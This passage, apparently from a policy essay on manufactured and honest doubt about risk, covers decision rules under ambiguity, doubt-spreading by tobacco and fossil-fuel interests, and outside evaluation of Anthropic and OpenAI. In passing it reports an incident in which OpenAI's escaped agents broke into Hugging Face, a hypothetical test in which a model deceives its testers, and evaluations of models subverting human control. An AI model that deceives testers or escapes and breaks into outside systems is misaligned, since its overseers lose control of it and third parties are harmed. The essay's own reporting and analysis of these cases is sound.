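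If the credible range for *p* is 0.10 to 0.20, regulation has the lower expected cost throughout, so a regulator will adopt it under either rule. Now suppose the manufacturer persuades her that *p* could be as low as 0.01. At that probability, the expected cost is 1 without regulation and 5.2 with it, so under the unanimity rule she will now leave the product alone. Under the worst-case rule, she still looks at the top of the range, where the expected cost is 20 without regulation and 9 with it, so she regulates as before.

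Suppose instead that the range is initially 0.01 to 0.05, where regulation costs more than it saves at every probability. The regulator won't regulate under either rule. If campaigners then persuade her that *p* could be as high as 0.20, she will regulate under the worst-case rule but not under the unanimity rule, because the range still includes 0.01.

| Credible range of *p* | Worst-case rule | Unanimity rule, no regulation by default | Unanimity rule, regulation by default |
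|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.20 | Regulate | Regulate | Keep regulation |
| 0.01–0.20 | Regulate | Do not regulate | Keep regulation |
| 0.01–0.05 | Do not regulate | Do not regulate | Repeal regulation |

If a regulator acts only when every credible estimate shows a serious risk, a manufacturer can block action with one respectable low estimate, without refuting the high ones. If the regulator acts on the worst credible estimate, a low estimate is useless, and the manufacturer has to discredit the most frightening study. Campaigners, by contrast, have to discredit every low estimate in the first case but need only one credible high estimate in the second. Both sides will argue about which estimates are credible enough to count, since a single outlier can decide the matter.

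In these examples the middle of the range moves as well as its ends, but widening the range around a fixed middle has the same effects. If the range grows from 0.10–0.20 to 0.05–0.25, its middle stays at 0.15, but regulation is no longer cheaper at every probability, so the unanimity rule blocks it. If the range grows from 0.03–0.05 to 0–0.08, its middle stays at 0.04, but the worst-case rule now favours regulation, because at 0.08 regulation costs 6.6 and doing nothing costs 8. A regulator who decided by the middle of the range would not change her mind in either case.

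In the last column of the table, the default is reversed: the regulation is already in force, and the regulator will repeal it only if repeal is better at every credible probability. She repeals it when the range is 0.01 to 0.05 but keeps it when the range widens to 0.01 to 0.20. Greater doubt therefore favors keeping the regulation, whereas it favored leaving the product unregulated when that was the default. The worst-case rule doesn't depend on the default, so its results are the same in both cases.

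Under Robert Kehoe's rule, leaded petrol stayed on sale, and restricting it required something close to unanimity. Yandell Henderson proposed that manufacturers first prove the fuel harmless, which would have kept it off the market on the same thin evidence. Laws can also change the default. New York's duties for large AI developers begin in January 2027, and opponents will then have to persuade legislators to remove them. Such a default is not always strong, since European legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before they took effect.

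Doubt about whether regulation works can lead a regulator who judges options by their worst case to switch from regulating a product to leaving it alone. If regulation might not reduce the harm, its worst case at *p* = 0.20 costs 5 + 20 = 25, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) make the same point about climate change in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, where the only outcome worse than suffering the damage is paying a great deal to prevent it and then suffering it anyway.

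TranSpread's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a climate model by Peixin Liu and co-authors in which the decision-maker dislikes ambiguity but does not look only at the worst case. Without ambiguity, the best policy in the model cuts emissions by 51.5%. Aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions raises the cut to 56.9%, and aversion to ambiguity about economic damage raises it to 54.1%. Aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions lowers it to 48.8%. An opponent of regulation would therefore do better to raise doubts about the cost of the remedy than about the danger, at least with this kind of decision-maker.

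### The two rules applied to climate change

Chambers and Melkonyan applied the two rules to a deliberately simple model of climate policy, in which one decision-maker looks a hundred years ahead. In the bad outcome, the world warms by more than 5°C and consumption under business as usual falls by 22%. A more cautious path would leave people with 20% more to consume than business as usual in that outcome, but 2% less if the warming is mild.

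The probability of the bad outcome, estimated from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change charts, is between 4% and 12%. The cautious path is worth taking if the probability is above a threshold, which falls between 6.4% and 8.1% depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. Since the estimated range extends to both sides of the threshold, she takes the cautious path under the worst-case rule and rejects it under the unanimity rule, whatever her attitude to risk. With a single estimate of 7.5%, her choice depends on that attitude.

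They also allowed for mixtures of the two paths and varied how much she cared about the future. In every version she accepted some costly policies under the worst-case rule and none under the unanimity rule. In one typical version, the bad outcome would have to destroy 58% of consumption instead of 22% for her to accept one under unanimity. If the lowest credible probability were 1% instead of 4%, it would have to destroy more than 90%. Making the cautious path cheaper was more effective. When it cost 1% of consumption in the mild outcome instead of 2%, she accepted some climate policies under both rules.

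The result depends on the range Chambers and Melkonyan chose. Both rules would have favoured the cautious path if the range had started above 8.1%, and neither would have if it had ended below 6.4%. But they did not choose the numbers to produce a conflict, and the gap between the rules was much larger than the differences over risk and future generations that economists had been debating.

Neither rule is obviously unreasonable. Chambers and Melkonyan cite earlier work that links the unanimity rule to choices a person can convince others are right, and the worst-case rule to choices others cannot convince her are wrong. An official who expects a company to challenge her in court may need to convince others that she is right, and if so, a few dissenting experts can stop her more easily. Someone responsible for preventing a disaster may be satisfied with a choice that others cannot convince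 her is wrong, which makes her easier to alarm. Chambers and Melkonyan conclude that choosing between the rules is an ethical decision, and that economists who present the resulting advice as purely scientific are using it as rhetoric.

### When doubt lowers belief

Companies can also benefit from doubt more simply, by persuading people that harm is less likely. Bramoullé and Orset model this effect. In their model, scientists believe with probability *p* that an industry's pollution is harmful. The industry can pay for reports that the pollution is harmless, and citizens mistakenly treat each report as an independent experiment. The government then sets the pollution limit that would be best if the citizens were right.

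Suppose that an experiment gives the correct answer with probability *r*, and let *k* = *r*/(1 − *r*). After *m* industry reports, the citizens' belief that the pollution is harmful is

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*^*m*).

Under the formula, each report divides the odds of harm by *k*. If citizens think each report is two-thirds reliable, *k* is 2. Scientists who are 90% sure of harm put the odds at 9 to 1. One industry report reduces the citizens' odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. A second reduces their belief to 69% and a third to 53%, even though all three reports are worthless.

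The citizens end up with a single, definite probability that is wrong. In the earlier example, a fall from 90% to 53% would not have prevented regulation, because regulation was worthwhile at anything above 6.25%. In Bramoullé and Orset's model, however, the government relaxes the pollution limit a little with every fall in belief, so the industry gains even if most citizens still suspect its pollution is harmful.

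How much the industry spends depends on how likely scientists think harm is. In one of Bramoullé and Orset's numerical examples, the industry does nothing while scientists put the probability of harm below 30%, because it has too little to gain. Between 30% and 97%, it pays for just enough reports to keep the citizens' belief at 30%, however worried the scientists become. Above 97%, it stops paying for reports, and the citizens' belief jumps from 30% to the scientists' level.

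The industry gives up because the reports become too expensive. If citizens think each report is two-thirds reliable, lowering their belief to 30% takes little more than one report when scientists are 50% sure, but more than six when they are 97% sure. Cutting back gradually would not help, because the first few reports achieve little against a strong consensus. Two reports would lower citizens' belief only from 97% to 89%, which would hardly affect the pollution limit. The industry therefore does best with either a large campaign or none.

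Bramoullé and Orset suggest that this explains why tobacco companies, and more recently some opponents of climate policy, suddenly changed their official positions. It may be part of the reason, but the tobacco companies kept disputing the science for decades after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, and by the time they stopped they also faced lawsuits and the release of their own documents. The citizens in the model never learn to distrust industry reports, whereas real people sometimes find out who paid for a study and discount it. If citizens discounted the reports completely, *k* would be 1 and the industry would have no reason to pay for them.

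In the model, a government that follows public opinion can also be a poor sponsor of research. It is content when citizens feel safe, even if they are wrong, so it may fund too little research, or just enough to produce results the industry can use to change people's minds. In an example where scientists begin 90% sure of harm, society achieves about a tenth of the welfare it could have had. If an independent agency sets the research budget instead, society achieves about half. The agency funds so much research that scientists are likely to become nearly certain, one way or the other, which makes it hard for the industry to change people's minds.

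### Whether vague messages help the sender

A company may also keep its message vague instead of making false claims. Game theorists have asked when a sender can gain from being vague to a receiver who dislikes ambiguity but understands what the sender is doing.

*Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2021) gives the example of a politician who wants a voter to choose the status quo, whose results she knows, over a new policy that might turn out better or worse. With no further information, the voter would choose the new policy, but the politician can commission a study to influence her. If she knows exactly how often the study gives each result in each situation, he can get her to choose the status quo at most three-quarters of the time.

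An earlier theory by Beauchêne, Li and Li implied that he could do better with an ambiguous study. He could, for instance, commission one that revealed the truth in code, without telling the voter what each result meant. Whatever the result, she would have no idea whether the new policy was good or bad, and if she then used the worst-case rule, she would always choose the status quo.

Cheng objects that the trick works only if the voter abandons her own plan. Before the study began, she could foresee that she would learn nothing from its coded result, so she would have planned to choose the new policy whatever the result. If she keeps to this plan, the politician gains nothing from the code. Cheng proves this in general for cases where both sides use the worst-case rule and the receiver is what economists call dynamically consistent, meaning she sticks to the plan that looked best in advance.

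Real people may well behave like the inconsistent voter. Someone who was ready to stop smoking might read a confusing study and decide to wait for a clearer one, even though the study gave her no reason to think cigarettes were safer. A legislator could guard against this mistake by deciding before a study came out which results would change her vote.

Under other conditions, a sender can gain from ambiguity even when the receiver is consistent. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, show that this is possible for a sender who is not too averse to ambiguity, but never when the receiver has only two actions available. There must also be two ways of producing the message that the sender and receiver rank in the same order.

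In their example, a bank regulator designs a stress test for an investor who can choose among three investments, one of them a harmful speculation. A fully informative test is better for both than an uninformative one. But if the investor were too confident that the test was informative, a bad result would lead her to speculate. With known odds, the regulator's best option is equivalent to using the informative test three-quarters of the time. If the odds are ambiguous, an ambiguity-averse investor acts as though the uninformative test were more likely than it is. The regulator can then use the informative test more often without leading her to speculate, and both gain.

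This theory fits the tobacco industry poorly. If a regulator is consistent and can only approve or ban a product, vagueness would not help the manufacturer. With a third option, such as a warning label, it might help, but only if the regulator and manufacturer shared some interest in better information. The theory also assumes that the receiver knows what methods the sender might be using, but the cigarette companies hid unwelcome findings and their part in producing welcome ones. They probably gained more by misleading people about the evidence than by exploiting a dislike of ambiguity.

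### How people respond to uncertain dangers

Some surveys find that people are cautious about uncertain harms. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) reports surveys that asked Americans whether they would pay various amounts to remove possible dangers from their drinking water. In a survey of 2,797 people about bisphenol-A, a chemical that can leak from plastic bottles, those who thought it put them at risk would pay an average of $205 a year, those who were unsure would pay $174, and those who thought it did not would pay $60. In a survey of 812 people about the weedkiller atrazine, the corresponding averages were $229, $168 and $83.

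People who were unsure were therefore closer to those who felt at risk than to those who felt safe. Viscusi and colleagues consider this an overreaction. Using the value economists usually put on preventing a death, they calculate that the average payments would make sense only if each danger killed around 5,000 Americans a year, about as many as die from all work injuries. Available evidence suggested the true risks were far lower.

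That comparison counts only deaths, though the survey questions mentioned hormones and birth defects in animals, which people might reasonably pay to avoid. The payments were also hypothetical. Respondents sorted themselves into the three groups, so the unsure ones may already have been more anxious or more careful. The surveys therefore do not show that making people less sure of a risk will make them pay more to avoid it.

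Another survey asked about traces of prescription drugs in drinking water, a danger it said scientists did not understand. It ran several times between May 2008 and October 2009, while national news stories on the subject rose from 109 to 296. Later respondents were less willing to pay the higher amounts, with a difference of six percentage points at $200. Viscusi and colleagues suggest that the coverage made the danger more familiar and less ambiguous, although people's finances also worsened over the same period.

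All these surveys offered people a remedy that was certain to work at a stated price. Only the harm was uncertain, and doubt is most likely to make people cautious under those conditions. In the climate campaign, by contrast, the industry's economists also made the remedy look expensive.

Viscusi and colleagues argue that ambiguity can be a good reason to wait, because people can learn from experience. In a two-round gamble that pays 1 for each success, suppose option A succeeds half the time. Option B has an unknown chance of success, with every value equally likely, so its first round also pays 0.5 on average. A player starts with B. If it succeeds, its estimated chance of success rises to two-thirds and she stays with it. If it fails, she switches to A. This strategy earns about 1.08 on average, while choosing A twice earns 1.

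The calculation assumes that the player sees the first round's result before choosing again. But chronic lead poisoning took years to appear, and the industry funded nearly all the research that could have detected it. Waiting is worth much less when nobody is collecting independent evidence. It can also be worth less when a mistake is permanent. Viscusi and colleagues cite a 1974 argument by Arrow and Fisher that a society should develop less land than the average forecast would justify if it cannot undo the development later. The same reasoning favours keeping any option that people could not recover once lost.

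Other studies find that doubt makes people less willing to act. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment that varied what 1,000 Americans were told about scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Even a small minority of dissenting scientists made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they had assumed that scientists agreed.

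This helps explain why a company might want to recruit a few dissenters, but it does not show that people dislike ambiguity. Dissent can also lower people's estimate of a danger, as in Bramoullé and Orset's model, and that alone could explain the fall in support. Dissent might have less effect on opinions about catastrophe from AI, because anyone who follows that debate already knows experts disagree.

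Self-interest changes how people interpret ambiguity. In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Haisley and Weber (2010) had participants choose between a fairly equal division of money with another person and an unfair one that gave the other person less and made that person's payment depend on a lottery. Participants chose the unfair division more often when the other person's chance of winning was ambiguous than when it was known to be 50%.

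Someone who was averse to ambiguity on the other person's behalf would have done the opposite. *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, which describes the same kind of experiment, proposes that participants viewed the ambiguous lottery favorably because this let them keep more money and still feel fair. An executive whose bonus depends on a chatbot, or a smoker who does not want to quit, might similarly believe in all sincerity that unclear evidence of harm is reassuring. This could be one reason why doubt protected cigarettes, since the most eager listeners already had a reason to believe the message. However, the participants in these experiments were dividing small sums with strangers, and the experiments did not involve addiction.

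Climate policy requires many people to contribute to preventing a shared loss, and some laboratory experiments reproduce this. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues gave 180 German students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each student could pay up to €4 a round into a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

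Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it could be any of thirteen amounts from €0 to €240, all equally likely. For the remaining groups, a student in another room had set the odds of each amount without knowing what the numbers were for, and nobody else knew those odds. Groups contributed an average of €121.2 when they knew the threshold, €101.4 when they knew only the odds and €83.0 when the odds were ambiguous. All ten groups that knew the threshold reached it. Among the ten groups with ambiguous odds, contributions ranged from €26 to €118.

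Uncertainty about the threshold clearly reduced contributions, but the further effect of ambiguity is less certain. The difference between groups with known and ambiguous odds was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for the groups' initial proposals and first-round contributions. With only ten groups of each kind, it could be due to chance. But ambiguity may have lowered first-round contributions, in which case controlling for them would hide part of its effect. In the groups with ambiguous odds, 40% of students said they had given less than they had planned because others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold. Ambiguity may therefore reduce contributions partly by making people less sure that others will do their share.

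Brañas-Garza and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in June 2021 with 1,500 people representative of Spain's population. Participants were in groups of five, and each group had a safe holding €5 per member that a thief might empty. If the group contributed enough to improve the safe, a theft became less likely. The researchers made the chance of theft ambiguous for some participants, the amount the group needed for others, and both or neither for the rest. Their model of people who use the worst-case rule predicted the largest contributions when both were ambiguous, but average contributions were the same in all four conditions.

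The instructions did not draw attention to the missing probabilities, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues suspect that many people take a range and an exact figure to mean much the same thing. A company that loudly insisted nobody knew the odds might get a stronger reaction. Officials may also respond differently from the public. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite an experiment by Berger and Bosetti in which participants at the 2015 Paris climate conference were, on average, averse to ambiguity. If officials are more sensitive to ambiguity than voters, widening the range of estimates could affect regulators' decisions even if it doesn't change public opinion.

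Studies of what people would pay for climate policy also disagree. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Willingness to Pay for Climate Mitigation* (Aydogan, Eddai and colleagues, 2025) finds that ambiguity may reduce the effort people want their society to make, although many theorists argue that it should increase that effort. *Ambiguity of scientific probability predictions and willingness-to-pay for climate change mitigation policies* (Watanabe and Fujimi, 2022) estimates that most people prefer ambiguity when scientists give several probabilities for what a policy will achieve. If so, casting doubt on a remedy would be less effective than the worst-case rule implies.

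None of these experiments was about AI, and people may not react to a new technology as they do to polluted water or an insecure safe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines were about AI, but they varied which danger people read about, not how uncertain its probability was. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, researchers could tell some participants that an AI system had a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, and tell others that expert estimates ran from 1% to 9%. They could then describe a safety regulation to half of each group as a new proposal and to the other half as existing law. If participants mostly used the unanimity rule, the range would make them less willing both to adopt the regulation and to repeal it.

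## How to tell manufactured doubt from honest doubt

Doubt about a danger can delay a rule whether or not the doubt is sincere, but legislators can give it less weight if they know it was manufactured. Writing in 2018 about how companies might exploit doubts about superintelligence, Seth Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else, such as keeping a product on the market. Alarm can be politicised too, if someone raises it to win votes or donations.

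Baum accepted that one statement can express honest doubt and also serve the speaker's interests. A computer scientist may sincerely think superintelligence is impossible and also want to protect his field's funding. Outsiders seldom know which motive matters more. Baum thought that the psychologist Steven Pinker's arguments against worrying about superintelligence were poorly informed and that Pinker might have started from a conclusion about human progress, but Baum knew of no document that revealed Pinker's motives. Doubt can also stop being honest as it spreads. A professor may raise it sincerely in a journal, and a lobbyist who does not care whether it is right may then repeat it to a senator.

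### How true results can mislead

A campaign to manufacture doubt can work without false statements. In 1954 the cigarette companies' research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call the first of these practices selective sharing, which means publicising independent research only when it suits the sender. They built a computer model to test how badly it can mislead people.

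The scientists in the model compare a familiar option that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, without knowing at the start which is better. In each round, those who favour the new option test it, share their results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new option and run no tests. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that make the new option look bad.

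Under many of the conditions that Weatherall and colleagues simulated, the scientists all became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though the propagandist fabricated nothing and none of the scientists was biased. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

The propagandist relies on chance differences between studies. Suppose a chemical causes harm in 60% of trials, while a rival theory predicts 40%. With ten trials per study, about 17 in every 100 studies will find harm in fewer than half their trials by chance. With a hundred trials per study, fewer than 2 in 100 will. A company choosing from a hundred small studies can therefore expect about 17 that it can truthfully quote. If scientists had run the same thousand trials as ten larger studies, the company would usually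 have none.

A small study that finds harm in four trials out of ten divides the odds in favour of the 60% theory by (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25. A legislator who began 90% sure of that theory, and saw five such studies and nothing else, would end up less than 14% sure. Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would be wrong to treat studies that somebody had chosen for her as a fair sample.

The policymakers in the model make the same mistake, and they may also count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Real officials are sometimes more suspicious. But the model suggests a defence, because policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. Weatherall and colleagues also examined companies that fund their own studies and publish only the favourable ones. They found that this also works, though often less well than selective sharing, and they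 consider outright fraud riskier and often less effective than subtler methods. Journalists who try to be fair to both sides can unintentionally mislead the public in much the same way.

Campaigners can also spread alarm by publishing results selectively. Suppose a laboratory runs a safety test a thousand times and the model tries to deceive its testers in twelve of them. Someone who publishes only those twelve transcripts has told no lies, but readers cannot judge the danger without knowing about the other 988.

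### Whether anyone can define harmful dissent

If true statements can mislead, it may seem better to judge dissent by the damage it does. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to do this in a 2015 paper on climate scepticism. They argued that some dissent holds back science itself, because researchers must spend time answering fruitless objections and may become afraid to study certain subjects or defend their conclusions firmly. They proposed four conditions that, taken together, are enough to make dissent harmful:

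- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis under attack would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
- The research spares producers the cost of a false alarm by exposing the public to more danger.
- The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt had earlier described a case that seems to fit. Some industry-funded studies of bisphenol-A used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen, the hormone the chemical imitates, so the researchers could truthfully report finding no effect. None of the four conditions concerns motive, so a critic could fault these studies without knowing what anyone intended.

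Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no such criteria reliably separate harmful dissent from the useful kind. Scientists disagree about which standards apply and whether a study has violated them, and good research sometimes changes the standards. People also disagree about which consequences are severe and which risks are fair, because they have different values. De Melo-Martín and Intemann fear that officials or scientists who try to single out harmful dissent will also target honest critics, and that others will keep quiet to avoid being accused. They would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy and openly discuss the values behind policy disputes.

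Something like this happened to Candice Odgers, whose criticism of Jonathan Haidt came under suspicion after Meta's notes about him became public, although she had nothing to do with the notes. But people can call a piece of research harmful without having to silence the researcher. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are more useful for finding fault with a particular study than for deciding who may take part in a debate.

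The four conditions also suit some parts of the AI debate better than others. A vendor that tested its hiring software for bias on a carefully chosen group of applicants might meet all of them, since rejected applicants would bear most of the harm from a wrong result. The conditions are harder to apply to catastrophe, where there is no accepted hypothesis to dissent from. People who expect disaster and people who dismiss it both believe that following the other side's advice could have severe consequences, and researchers have not agreed on standards for estimating the odds.

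### When it matters who pays

The quality of an argument depends on its premises and reasoning, regardless of who pays for it. If a statistician employed by a cigarette company finds an arithmetical error in a cancer study, the error is real. The five signatories who had undisclosed ties to companies when they asked for evidence-based AI policy should have disclosed those ties, but the ties did not weaken their reasons.

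Payment matters more when listeners have to take something on trust. A reader can check a calculation, but she usually cannot check whether a company has published all its studies, or whether an expert would have reported the opposite result as readily. The five studies that misled the legislator were all sound, but she needed to know who had chosen them and why.

An assessment of Anthropic shows how readers may end up having to trust an argument they could otherwise have checked. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research between August and October 2026. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found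 most informative.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) describes ties that don't involve money, quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accounting rules would normally treat someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest.

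These ties matter mainly because readers cannot examine all of METR's evidence. They have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself puts it (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That makes Gyges's objection more serious, but it does not show that METR was too kind to Anthropic.

### Private statements and standards of proof

Outsiders cannot observe motives, so they have to judge by conduct. Doubt is more likely to be manufactured when the people raising it say one thing in private and another in public, demand stronger proof for claims they dislike, hide their funding, obstruct outside research, or refuse to say what evidence would change their minds. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, and none of them makes a claim false. The same signs, with the same limits, apply to people who spread alarm.

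A contradiction between private and public statements is the most telling sign, because it bears directly on what the speaker believed. Such contradictions were central to the case against the cigarette companies. Anthropic offers a much milder example. In August 2026 the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the report the company put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

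METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic left its own uncertainty out of the public version, which made that version more reassuring, though it did not tell the public the opposite of what it believed. The public knows about the difference because Anthropic gave METR the private version, which the cigarette companies would not have done.

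Private statements more often come out under legal pressure. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Because the commission can act against deceptive practices, its staff have a reason to compare what the companies told customers with what their employees wrote. However, the commission may find nothing wrong or never publish the documents.

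Companies are also easier to sue and subpoena than loosely organized campaigns or individual commentators, so investigators will expose more contradictions between companies' public and private statements even if campaigners are no more candid. Emails showing that an advocacy group privately dismissed a danger it was advertising to donors would be just as damaging as Meta's notes about Haidt.

Different standards of proof are easier to spot, because they often appear in published work. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The company might have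 examined the survey more closely if the answers had been alarming. But the miscounted answer may have been just a mistake.

Advocates of caution can be equally lenient with evidence they find useful. Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and estimates under other reasonable assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence about a different question. A campaigner who quoted the 12 as the speed of AI progress, while rejecting the staff survey from February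 as too weak, would be applying a double standard.

The same test applies to opponents of regulation. Marc Andreessen, for example, demands a testable hypothesis from people who fear catastrophe but offers none for his own reassurances. A critic who focuses on documented harms might accept a lawsuit's allegations as proof that a chatbot caused a death, yet demand a controlled trial before believing that a chatbot had prevented one.

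People can have good reasons to use unequal standards of evidence. A regulator may reasonably act on weaker evidence of danger than of safety if missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. But she should say that she is doing this and why, so that others can dispute how she weighs the harms. A speaker who claims to be following the science, but demands stronger evidence only for unwelcome findings, gives no reasons for the unequal standard that others could dispute.

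### Hidden funding and limits on outside research

Hidden funding prevents listeners from judging how far to trust a speaker. The clearest example in the 2026 elections was Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards. It does not have to name its donors, although Anthropic's gift to it is public. American law lets many politically active non-profits keep their donors private, whatever their views, and donors may want privacy because they fear harassment. But a group that asks AI companies to be more open has a particular reason to name its donors voluntarily.

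Obstructing outside research matters more for AI because a few companies hold most of the evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced the next month that it had begun with a team from METR. Six evaluators received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

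Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see this material and report "evidence and reasoned conclusions" to the public. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

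When METR published its assessment in November, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, and many people who fear catastrophe would not want rival laboratories to learn how to go faster. But outsiders could not tell if a company gave the same explanation for removing something embarrassing.

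METR did have the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on the Ethyl Corporation's veto over the Bureau of Mines, because a reader who knows that most of the best evidence is missing can at least treat the conclusions with more caution.

Redaction rights do not always leave such a large gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later assessment dealt with how Anthropic does its research, which is probably the information the company least wants competitors to have.

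OpenAI's programme has tighter limits. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own terms in detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can see several models' unedited reasoning and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

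Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will so learn least about systems that may be more capable than any on sale. The agreement has some safeguards. Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

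Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. They can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, and that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

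OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but finds that it does not meet the September promise. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. If that happens, the range of credible probabilities will stay wide partly because of OpenAI's rules, and nobody should cite the lack of a finding as evidence that the models are safe.

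Campaigners and critics usually have less to withhold, but they too can prevent others from checking their work. A group that publicises a frightening test result can keep its instructions to the model secret, or decline to say how many times it ran the test before getting that result.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Limits on what employees may tell outsiders can also be hard to interpret. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its escaped AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

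OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish the details. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation. Korbak says managers told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

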